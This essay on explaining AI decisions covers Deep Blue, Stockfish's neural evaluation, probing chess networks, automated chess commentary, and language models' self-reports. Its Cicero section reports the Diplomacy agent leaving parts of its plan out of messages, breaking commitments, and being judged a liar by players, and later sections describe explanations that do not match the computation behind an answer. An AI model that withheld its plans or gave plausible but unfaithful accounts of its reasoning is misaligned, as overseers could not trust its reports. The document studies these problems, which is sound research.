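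Deleting features one at a time and repeating a three-minute search after each deletion would take 8,000 searches, or nearly 17 days, for a single move. Testing every pair of features would take about 180 years. The work would be shorter because many features would be absent from any given position, but reading the code was still far from enough to explain why the machine had played a particular move.

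Deep Blue's choice of moves depended heavily on these features. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who did much of the work on Deep Blue's evaluation function, agreed that an engine with plenty of search but a poor evaluation function makes poor decisions. Hsu (1999), Deep Blue's chip designer, reports in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that the team changed the weights of positional features between games. Repeating a search from the second game would therefore require the weights used in that game as well as the machine, which IBM dismantled after the match.

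One move from the first game shows how badly an outsider can misread a machine's reasons. Kasparov, playing White, was winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 on its 44th move (44...Rd1). The move did nothing to stop his pawns, and the game ended after his reply. Andy Boyd, in an essay for the University of Houston, repeats the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the odd move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and that it badly shook his confidence. Foresight could have explained the move, since the alternative also seems to have been losing, and a machine that searched far enough ahead might have found that it would only delay defeat.

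Members of the Deep Blue team later attributed the move to a bug, but the published accounts differ on what the bug did. According to The Verge Today's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win over chess champ Kasparov*, Campbell told Silver that the program could not select a move, so it chose one at random. BB+ quotes a different account, from Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue*, in the chess forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*. Hsu writes that Deep Blue "intended" to play 44...Rf5, which would have prolonged the game, but a known bug made it play 44...Rd1 instead. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it that night, after it had troubled the team for more than a month.

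Hsu's version looks more reliable because he was on the team, names the move that should have appeared, and connects the fault to an earlier game. In the quotes in The Verge Today, Campbell confirms only that a bug occurred and may have misled Kasparov. The claim that the machine chose its move at random appears in the article's paraphrase of an interview Campbell gave about fifteen years after the match. Still, BB+ reasonably asks what "intended" means for a machine. It most likely means that the search had ranked 44...Rf5 first and something went wrong afterward.

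Developers can check the machine's logs, which IBM released only after it had decommissioned Deep Blue, according to an article in The Conversation. A log entry for move 44 that ended with 44...Rf5 as the preferred move would support Hsu's account, while an entry with no preferred move would support the story of the random choice. If the bug had corrupted the search itself, however, the log might show 44...Rd1 as the best move, along with a score. Because a log records only what the program computed, someone would still have to compare it with the code to find out whether the program worked as intended.

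Later retellings confused the story further. The journalist Klint Finley links the bug to a move that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praised as a refined way of "defending while ahead". This can't be 44...Rd1, because Deep Blue was losing when it played that move. The description fits the second game, which Deep Blue won and in which Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened. The Conversation attributes the play in that game to a deliberate change in the code. While training with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, the team had learned that it can be better to line pieces up behind a closed file and choose later when to open it, so the programmers added this to the program. On these accounts, Kasparov mistook a programming error for deep thought in the first game and deliberately written code for human intervention in the second. Both of his explanations were plausible, and he couldn't inspect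 the program to find out that they were wrong.

### Stockfish replaces its written evaluation

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation function worked like the invented one above, but with many more terms. A developer could type a command and see a table with separate figures for White and Black in each row. Each row covered a group of terms, including mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). If a score looked wrong, the developer could find the row responsible, read the code behind it, change it and search again.

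People had chosen and named the terms, but they had not chosen all of the weights. The developers tested and tuned the weights with Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play huge numbers of games between versions of the engine. An automatic procedure could adjust many weights at once, repeatedly moving them in the direction that won more games. The reason for setting a king-safety weight to 50 rather than 45, for example, was often that 50 had scored better.

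In August 2020 the Stockfish team announced a second way of evaluating positions, called NNUE, a rearranged abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". The idea came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The developers trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate in one step roughly the score a short search would give.

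The first version of the network worked like this:

1. For each player, the input is a list of about 41,000 yes-or-no facts. Each one combines the square of that player's king with the type and square of another piece, for example "my king is on g1 and I have a pawn on e2". At most 30 of them are true at once.
2. Every fact has a column of 256 learned numbers. The engine adds up the columns of the facts that are true, which produces 256 totals for each player.
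3. The two sets of totals go through two small layers of 32 units each and come out as a single score.

The first step explains the network's speed. When a pawn goes from e2 to e4, nearly all of the facts stay the same, and the engine only has to adjust the totals:

new totals = old totals − column for the pawn on e2 + column for the pawn on e4

If a king moves, all the facts for that player change, so the engine has to add up that player's columns again. The columns alone contain more than ten million numbers, none of them labeled, as in the lending network. The effect of the king's position may be spread over thousands of columns and depend on how the later layers use the totals.

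The new evaluation was far stronger than the classical version, winning 24,193 and losing 8,543 of 60,000 test games. It scored 63% of the available points, which corresponds to a gain of about 93 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength in chess.

The developers left the classical evaluation in Stockfish for another three years, mostly unused, and removed it in July 2023. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation. The classical evaluation made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code, and nobody had found a way to use it to improve the network or the search. It was used only to score positions quickly when one side was so far ahead in material that precision hardly mattered. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without it was between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points weaker. In the worst of these tests, that version lost 676 more games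 than it won. Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024, was the first official release without the classical evaluation. The Stockfish team's release notes describe a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

These tests measured only playing strength, but some users valued the old evaluation for other reasons. Soszynski (2023), in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, asked on a computer-chess forum what the option for switching off the network now did, and learned that the option no longer existed. Another user, Andrea, objected to the removal. He wrote that the classical evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched those in strategy books, and that users could turn each one on or off, whereas the network was a black box. He wanted to keep the old evaluation so that people could compare the two and understand the network better.

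But the comparison he had in mind would not explain the network's scores. If the network and the classical terms both gave a position +0.70, and most of the classical score came from mobility, the network might still have reached its figure in a completely different way. The classical terms would supply a justification that a player could learn from, much as Clancey's account of inhaled bacteria did for MYCIN's rule about alcoholism. They accurately broke down only the score they added up to, which Stockfish stopped using in most positions in 2020.

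Stockfish still offers a partial breakdown. Its evaluation command divides the network's score into a "material" part and a "positional" part, which correspond to two separate routes through the newer networks. It also prints a value for each piece on the board, which it calculates by removing the piece and evaluating the position again. This intervention can show, for example, that one knight is worth much more to the network's score than the other, but not whether that's because it attacks the king or because it blocks a pawn. The piece values also don't have to add up to the total, since a knight may be valuable only because a particular bishop supports it.

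The meaning of the score has also changed. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, rather than an advantage of one pawn.

### What the search still shows

Stockfish's search is still hand-written code, and it uses the network's score at the same point where it used the old total. A developer can still log which lines the search followed, where it stopped and which score it used there. A user on Soszynski's thread posted an example that shows how much a developer can learn this way. He had built two versions of a Stockfish-based engine with identical search code, one with the mixture of network and classical evaluation and the other with only the new network evaluation. He gave both a position in which White is a piece and two pawns down.

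| | Network plus classical | Network only |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 1.Qxa5 | 1.Rf4 |
| Score | −2.85 | 0.00 |
| Depth (longest line) | 24 (50) | 24 (31) |
| Positions searched | 234 million | 18 million |
| Time | 38 seconds | 3 seconds |

Although the searches used the same code and reached the same nominal depth, one examined 13 times as many positions as the other. The evaluation affects which lines a search abandons early, so changing it also changes which positions the search examines.

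The principal variation helps explain the score of 0.00. In its last few moves, White's queen gives check from d8 and then from f6, which repeats a position from two moves earlier. White can keep repeating these checks, and under the rules of chess repetition leads to a draw. The zero at the end of that line therefore probably comes from the rules and not from the network's judgment, and a player can verify the repetition on a board. It is harder to verify whether Black could have avoided the repetition, because the search rejected Black's alternatives partly because of scores the network gave to other positions, and those scores have no breakdown.

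The other engine's line starts with the queen taking a knight and runs for 23 moves, to an ending with a knight against a bishop. The rules don't settle the result there, so the −2.85 comes from the evaluation function. The developer can read every move up to that position but can't check the evaluation itself, because the engine gives it only as a number.

The new evaluation was very slightly weaker over 300,000 games in the official tests, although the user thought it was clearly better on his set of test positions. A few hand-picked positions are poor evidence of strength, and both listings come from searches that could have settled on different moves if they had run longer. In the second position he posted, both versions chose 1...Qh6, though the change in evaluation gave them different scores, −4.57 and −5.74.

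Learned evaluation does not make a search harder to repeat. The note on removing Stockfish's classical evaluation ends with the number 1444646, the number of positions that this version searches in a fixed benchmark. Anyone who builds the same version should get the same count, and a different count means the engine's behaviour has changed. This works because the benchmark uses a single processor thread and fixed limits. In serious analysis, an engine usually runs on several threads, which exchange results through shared memory in an order that depends on small differences in timing, so the same engine can give different moves for the same position. Engines with hand-written evaluation have this problem too.

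### Looking for chess concepts inside a network

If a network has no row for king safety, researchers can still look for signs that it computes something similar. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's internal activity. To build one for king safety, they run the network on thousands of positions, record the numbers in one of its layers, and label each position with a king-safety score from another source. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the recorded numbers, and test it on positions not used to fit it.

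In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from the network inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They probed different layers and copies of the network saved at different stages of training. Many of their labels came from named terms in the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a classical engine. Many of the concepts could be predicted well from the trained network, and most of them became predictable during a fairly short period early in training.

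The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's own score for a position from a few human concepts. Early in training, material accounted for most of what they could predict, and mobility and king safety became more important later. This resembles how people learn chess. However, the pattern describes many positions together, so it would not show that king safety was the reason for any particular move.

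A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a tiny network computes two internal numbers, *a* for material and *b* for king safety, and then calculates its score as follows:

score = 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*

A probe for king safety would be perfectly accurate, because it could read *b* directly. But if an engineer changed *b* from −0.50 to +0.50, the score would stay the same. Large networks can carry unused information like this for many reasons. The simplest is that the input contains the whole board, so a powerful enough probe can itself work out anything that follows from the board.

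A probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the concept being tested. If the king is in danger in 90% of the test positions with queens on the board and in 10% of those without, a probe that detected only queens would be right about king safety 90% of the time. Researchers can check for this by testing positions in which the queens stay on the board and only the danger varies, but they first have to think of queens as a possible explanation. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the concept in a form that a simple formula cannot extract.

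Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network normally guides a search, but they ran it alone, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it has stored about one square at a time.

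The researchers took puzzles that the network solved and changed each position slightly so that the solution no longer worked. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with its internal numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the network became much less likely to choose the right move, the numbers for that square had mattered. Some of the biggest effects came from the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. The team also trained a probe that identified this second move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line. The same kind of probe did far worse on a network with random weights.

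Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a probe alone. The probe shows that the future move can be read from the network, and the replacements show that information stored at that move's square affects the choice. However, the results apply to puzzles with one clear solution, which the researchers selected because looking ahead should matter in them. The network might handle a quiet position quite differently. The numbers for a square may also contain information besides the future move, and replacing them changes all of it.

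*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the Leela network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and can consider more than one line. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions, so developers can't assume that a given move came from looking ahead just because some moves do.

*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which moves the Leela network would favour if it stopped after each of its layers. The network's move rankings changed until late in the computation. In some puzzles, it favoured the right move in a middle layer and then switched to a wrong one. A probe on that middle layer would have found the solution, and someone could easily have concluded that the network "knew" the answer, even though it finally chose a different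 move.

Probes also depend on researchers having a name for what they are looking for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the lines its search preferred from those it rejected, without starting from human labels. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these patterns, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players is a small group, and practice may explain part of the gain. But if the patterns are real, some of what drives AlphaZero's moves has no name in chess, and even good probes for familiar concepts would miss it.

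### Written and learned parts compared

The written column below covers hand-written search code and evaluation terms, and the learned column covers networks such as NNUE and those in AlphaZero and Leela.

| What a developer can do | Written parts | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Follow every line of code and every logged step, though Deep Blue produced billions of steps per move | Print every weight and internal number, none of which has an intended meaning |
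| Reproduce | Repeat a search exactly with the same version, weights and limits on one thread | Do the same, given the same network file |
| Name | Use the programmer's names for terms, which may be misleading | Look for known concepts with probes, which can miss unnamed ones and find unused ones |
| Alter | Delete or reweight a single term and search again | Take a piece off the board or replace internal numbers, often changing several things at once |
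| Test a stated reason | Check it against the code and log, then see whether the move changes without the term | See whether the move changes after an intervention, with less certainty about what the intervention changed |

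## When a game-playing system explains a move in words, what is it reporting?

Several research groups have built programs that turn a chess engine's output into sentences, and some game-playing systems write about their own moves. How much these sentences can reveal about a choice depends on what information the part that writes receives from the part that chooses the move. A separate commentary program may receive only a rating of the move. In Cicero, a program from Meta that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, the writing part receives the planned orders from a planner. When a language model plays chess on its own, the same network produces both the move and the explanation.

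### Commentators that write about other people's moves

Much of the research on chess commentary relies on GameKnot, a website where members annotate games move by move. The standard collection pairs about 298,000 moves with comments.

Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, built a neural engine into the program that writes the text. The engine turns the board into a list of numbers, which it uses to rate the possible moves and estimate each player's chance of winning. What the writing network receives depends on the kind of comment:

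- For a comment on a move's quality, it receives the board before and after the move and the change in the estimated chance of winning.
- For a comparison, it receives the move played and the move the engine would have preferred.
- For a comment on plans, it receives a series of moves from the engine playing on against itself.

Some of the engine's computation therefore reaches the text. But training rewarded the writing network for reproducing what GameKnot members had written, whether or not their reasons resembled anything in the engine. The researchers also kept adjusting the engine during this stage, partly to make the comments more like human ones. In one sample, the system gave a reason why White had defended a knight, and the researchers counted this as a strength. White was a GameKnot player, so the comment was a guess about the player's motive.

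Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, passed much less information to the writer, which makes its influence easier to trace. They used separate models to tag each human comment with the verdict it gave on the move and any alternative it recommended. A language model then learned to write comments from the board, the move and the tags. When the system comments on a new game, the Leela engine supplies the tags. It bases the verdict on this difference:

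loss = P(win after Leela's best move) − P(win after the move played)

If the best move gives a 62% chance of winning and the move played gives 45%, the loss is 17 percentage points, and fixed cutoffs turn this into a label such as "mistake". The label and the recommended move come from Leela, but the language model writes the rest of the comment. One published comment begins with "!", the usual sign for a good move, which matched Leela's evaluation. The explanation that follows, that White's rooks cannot move, is wrong. A reader could learn from this comment how Leela rated the move, but not why.

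Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used concepts extracted from Leela's chess network to help OpenAI's GPT-4o explain moves. They trained probes for 21 concepts, including king safety and passed pawns, on a late layer of the network, with labels from Stockfish 8. For each move, they compared the concept scores before and after it, then gave GPT-4o the concepts that changed most, the engine's evaluation and a list of attacks on the board. For one queen move to d3, the concepts were pawns, Black's passed pawns and White's king safety. GPT-4o wrote that the move would support the advance of the passed pawn on c3.

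This explanation doesn't establish why Leela favoured the move. The paper describes the concepts as ones the engine "focuses on", and cites the probes' average accuracy of 91% as evidence that the model uses them. But as with the AlphaZero probes, accuracy alone doesn't show that the network uses a concept. Another weakness is that the comparison before and after the move measures the move's effects, which may not be the reasons Leela favoured it. Moving a queen usually changes its side's mobility, whether or not mobility made the move attractive. A researcher could test the passed-pawn explanation by altering Leela's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associates with passed pawns, then checking whether Leela still favoured the queen move.

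### What the raters were asked to judge

The evaluations of these systems measured the quality of the comments, not whether they reported how the system chose its move. Zang and colleagues scored comments by how closely their wording matched human comments, and paid ten workers to rate them from 1 to 5. On accuracy, which meant correctly describing the board and the move, their best system scored 3.91 and the human comments 3.88. A simple program that filled in fixed templates scored highest, at 4.03.

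Lee and colleagues asked people who had solved chess puzzles to choose between two sets of comments. The raters preferred the new system's comments to those of an earlier system, from 2018, in at least 72% of cases. They preferred them to comments from a similar language model that was given the board but no tags in only 54% to 59% of cases, so the information from Leela made a modest difference to their preferences. Some raters also disagreed with comments that correctly reflected Leela's assessment, so a comment could lose votes for being accurate about the engine's verdict.

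Kim and colleagues had five fairly strong players score comments on 50 moves, with these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the comments | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| GameKnot members | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with the engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with the evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o alone wrote far more fluently than the GameKnot members but was wrong far more often. The concepts brought it close to human correctness, mostly by reducing simple mistakes. The error rate for illegal moves and non-existent pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20. The rate for misjudging the move or position hardly changed, at 0.32 without the concepts and 0.34 with them, even though the prompt now contained the engine's judgment. Including that judgment in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that the commentary follows it.

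Kim and colleagues also built an automatic scorer, a language model that used the engine's evaluation to judge whether a comment was relevant and complete. This comes closest to comparing the comments with the engine, but it uses only the engine's evaluation, not the calculation behind it. A comment could get full marks in any of these evaluations even if nothing it mentioned had affected the engine. The moves were also played by people, so there was no engine decision for the comments to explain. If these systems were used on an engine's own games, their comments might justify the moves well, but they would not be reports of how the engine chose them.

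### How Cicero's plan shapes its messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. No agreement is binding. A message such as "I'll move to the North Sea" describes a decision, and the recipient can check it against the sender's orders a few minutes later.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero in 40 online games against people who had not been told that one of their opponents in those games was an AI. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once. Meta summarizes how it writes a message in four steps:

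1. Cicero predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planner refines these predictions and selects orders for Cicero and for the recipient of the message. Together, these orders are called the intent.
3. A language model writes several candidate messages from the board, the earlier messages and the intent.
4. Filters remove candidates that are nonsensical, conflict with the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

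Cicero recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version of its own orders.

To teach the language model to follow an intent, the researchers needed examples of messages paired with the orders behind them. They had nearly 13 million messages from human games, but people lie and change their minds in Diplomacy, so the orders a player submitted might not match an earlier message. The researchers left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, trained another model to infer the orders that a conversation pointed to, and used its predictions to label the messages. On a small test set, the labels scored 97% for agreement with the messages' content.

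The planner's orders do influence the text. When the researchers gave the language model three different plans for England in the same position, its messages changed with the plan. But the messages could omit parts of the plan. Two of the plans put an army in Norway, and one of these also sent a fleet to the Barents Sea against Russia. Under both, England sent Russia the same message, asking only whether it minded an army in Norway. England mentioned the fleet move in a message to Germany.

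Two expert players, both of whom co-wrote the paper, judged messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The messages had not yet been through the filtering step.

| What the language model received | Messages consistent with the plan |
|---|---|
| Past messages only | 76% |
| Past messages and the game state | 83% |
| Past messages, the game state and the intent | 93% |

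The 93% is less impressive because a version that had never seen the plan scored 83%. That version had no more to go on than an informed outsider, but a message that mentions no orders is easily consistent with any plan. The ten-point difference is the evidence that the text carried information from the planner. In a separate test, the filter for conflicts with the intent caught 65% of the mismatches.

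The plan constrained some parts of a message much more tightly than others:

| Part of a message | Source of its content |
|---|---|
| Cicero's orders for this turn | The orders the planner selected |
| Orders proposed to the recipient | The orders best for Cicero, among those the recipient seemed likely to accept or play |
| Orders for later turns | A model that imitates human players |
| Reasons for an order | The language model, with no reason supplied by the planner |

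The last row matters most here. The planner does have something that could count as a reason. It selects the orders with the highest total on this formula:

total = expected value + 0.003 × log(probability that a person would give these orders after this conversation)

The expected value depends on what the planner predicts the other players will do. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England refused, the planner estimated a roughly 90% chance that England would attack and kept the French armies on the coast. If Cicero had then written "I'm staying on the coast because I expect you to attack", the reason would have matched the planner's prediction. But the intent contains only orders, not the 90% estimate or the expected values, so the language model would have had to infer the reason from the board and the conversation, as an outsider could easily have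 done here.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the intents they used were too limited to control how Cicero explained its actions. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, add that the language model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions. To filter out its worst attempts, they took openings from human messages, such as "I moved to the English Channel because", and had a weaker model with little knowledge of the game complete them. They then trained a classifier to distinguish these completions from ones that people had written. This can remove clumsy reasons, but because the filter selects for plausibility, a human-sounding reason can pass even if it had nothing to do with the planner's choice.

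Another filter estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and removed those that would hurt them. If Cicero planned to attack a neighbour, a message announcing the attack would be faithful to the plan, but the filter might discard it for giving the plan away.

### Did Cicero do what it wrote?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 further games in which people knew they were playing with an AI. They trained a program to extract intended orders from messages, then compared these with the orders each player submitted. If a player committed to an order but did not submit it, the program flagged a broken commitment.

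| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Only 51% of the program's flags were correct, and it found 71% of the broken commitments in a sample the researchers checked. If those rates held for Cicero's messages to people, about 27 of the 53 flags were correct and the true total was about 38, still well under 1%. However, many messages commit the sender to nothing, so Cicero broke a larger share of its actual promises than these percentages suggest. Of 8,878 utterances that annotators had labelled to train the program, about half contained no intended move. The program also missed broader deceptions, such as a false offer of an alliance.

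Cicero can break a commitment that accurately reported its plan at the time. Suppose it tells England it will move to the North Sea, and plans to, but a later message from Germany leads the planner to choose another move. To find out whether a message was false when Cicero sent it, a researcher would have to compare it with Cicero's intent at that moment, which its developers can record. The submitted orders also can't show whether a stated reason was true, because Cicero could move to the North Sea as promised and still have given a false reason for going there.

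The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, against 7.1% of the messages from other people, although the program flagged broken commitments about half as often in Cicero's messages. "Lie" covers more than broken promises about orders, and knowing an AI was in the game may have made the players suspicious. Even so, their impressions would have been a poor substitute for checking the orders.

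### When one language model plays and explains

A language model that plays chess can write its move as text and then continue with an explanation. The model has no separate intent that could be recorded. As with the language model's explanation of the loan refusal, this explanation could draw on whatever produced the move or only on familiar chess commentary.

One of Kim and colleagues' experiments shows how a true explanation could omit part of the cause. They gave GPT-4o positions in which one move gives checkmate. It found the move in 56.4% of them without help and in 73.6% when the prompt mentioned that a mate was available. When the prompt included the engine's analysis, which contained the answer, it solved at least 95%. The experiment counted solutions, but if someone had then asked the model why it chose each mating move, "Because it is checkmate" would have been true every time,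 and any engine could have confirmed it. Yet in roughly 17 of every 100 problems, the model needed the hint to find the move, and when given the analysis, it might have copied the answer. An explanation that left out the hint or the analysis would be incomplete.

A mistaken explanation can also be faithful. GPT-4o's comments often referred to pieces that were not on the board. If a model chose a move because it misread the board in this way, "this attacks the rook" could be false about the board and still accurately describe why the model chose the move. Newer models may misread fewer positions, which would raise their correctness scores without showing whether their explanations had become more faithful.

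Suppose a model playing White moves its bishop to g5 and writes that this pins Black's knight on f6 to the queen on d8, meaning that if the knight moves, the bishop can take the queen. A strong player or an engine can confirm that the pin exists and that the move is good. A tester could check whether the pin affected the choice by moving the queen to another reasonable square, which removes the pin, and running the model 20 times on each position. If the model plays the bishop move 18 times with the pin and 17 times without it, the pin probably made little difference. The model may have chosen the move because bishops often go to g5 in its training games. If the count drops from 18 to 3, the pin is much more likely to have influenced the choice, although moving the queen also changes other things, such as which squares it defends.

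| | The model's choice depended on a supposed pin | The choice did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The pin exists | True of the position and of the process | True of the position, false of the process |
| The pin does not exist | False of the position, true of the process | False of both |

Engine analysis can show whether an explanation is right about the position, but testing whether it describes how the model chose the move takes an intervention. Suppose a model moves its bishop and says, "if Black takes the bishop, I will give check on f7". An engine can determine whether the check is sound, and a tester can make Black take the bishop and see what the model plays. If the model gives the check, its statement predicted its behaviour, but that doesn't prove it had considered the check before moving the bishop. It might have found the check only after Black captured, or followed the line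 because its earlier sentence was still in the text.

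## Does a language model have access to the causes of its own answers?

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it runs the same network on a longer text. By the time the applicant asks why the bank refused her, the model has already written its verdict, so the explanation can't affect that verdict. Asking afterward avoids a problem raised by Herrewijnen and colleagues: requesting an explanation along with a decision may change the decision.

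When the network writes its explanation, it can use numbers it computed while producing "refused". At every token, each layer stores some of its numbers, and the layers at later tokens can read them through a mechanism called attention. But a layer can read only what the network had computed at the earlier token before reaching that same layer. If the network computed the refusal only near its last layers, it can use that result for the explanation only in its last layers, where little computation remains to turn it into a sentence.

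Part of the cause may also lie outside the network. If the network gives "refused" a probability of 60% and "approved" 40%, a separate routine picks one of the words at random, using those probabilities. On another run, the model might have approved the loan and explained why the applicant deserved it. The stored activity contains information about the two probabilities, but the network never receives the random number that determined which word was picked.

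Ordinary training does little to make the explanation match any of this. The network first learns from human text, with all its ready-made explanations, and developers then usually train it further on ratings of its replies. A rater can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but can't see the internal activity behind the answer. Both stages reward a good explanation, and they reward an accurate self-report only when the two happen to coincide. (Developers can also train a model specifically to report on itself, which is a separate matter.)

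### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared an explanation with the computation behind the answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers traced a different one:

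- One path worked with approximate sizes. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and estimated that the sum was near 92.
- Another path worked with the last digits. It had in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers identified the paths in four steps:

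1. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of number.
2. They labelled features by looking at what activated them. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
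3. Starting from the output "95", they calculated how much each active feature had contributed, worked back to the input, and discarded the minor contributions. They call the result an attribution graph.
4. They suppressed groups of features in the original network to see whether the effects matched the graph.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 but left the features for the approximate size mostly intact. The answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, since adding 39 and 59 by the school method also gives 98. The intact size features are better evidence against carrying, because the tens in the school method depend on the sum of the last digits, so disrupting the last digits should have disturbed the tens as well.

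The model's explanation was partly right, because the network did combine the 6 and the 9 in a separate step. The explanation also described carrying and adding the tens, but the traced paths included neither. It is still a correct justification of the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95.

The tracing method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. The substitute doesn't reproduce the network exactly, and the difference appears in the graphs as error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. It could therefore have missed a carrying step, although such a step probably contributed little to the answer.

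The researchers also did not trace the explanation itself. When they repeated their analysis on the longer conversation, they again started from "95" and not from the words "carried the 1". They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. This is plausible, but a graph of the answer can't confirm it. A graph that started from the word "carried" might show whether the explanation used anything left over from the addition.

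### Stated reasons that fit the trace

In one of the paper's medical examples, the explanation and the trace agree. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about for a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. It chose visual disturbances, and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed that features for preeclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder or bile duct problem. The diagnosis in the explanation had therefore influenced the answer.

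In another example, about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Its stated reason was that chest pain could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. Features for that condition did support the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the danger to life had played any part.

The model's explanation correctly named preeclampsia as the diagnosis behind its answer, but this doesn't show that the model had any access to its own process. Medical textbooks connect these symptoms through the same diagnosis, so a doctor who saw only the question and the answer would have given the same reason. Addition is different because the network doesn't use the textbook method. A test for privileged access therefore has to compare the model's explanation with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson called for.

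### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this comparison between pairs of language models. They asked a model about the response it would give to a prompt, without letting it write the response first. For example, they asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the option that favours wealth. They then ran each prompt separately to see how the model responded.

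Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of task that were not in the training.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
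|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama much less well than Llama predicted itself, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was less than one percentage point.

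Two further results suggest that the models used more than their training examples. The training showed only the most likely answer to each prompt, but the models' predictions also reflected how likely the alternatives were. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On this kind of task, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on the other model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

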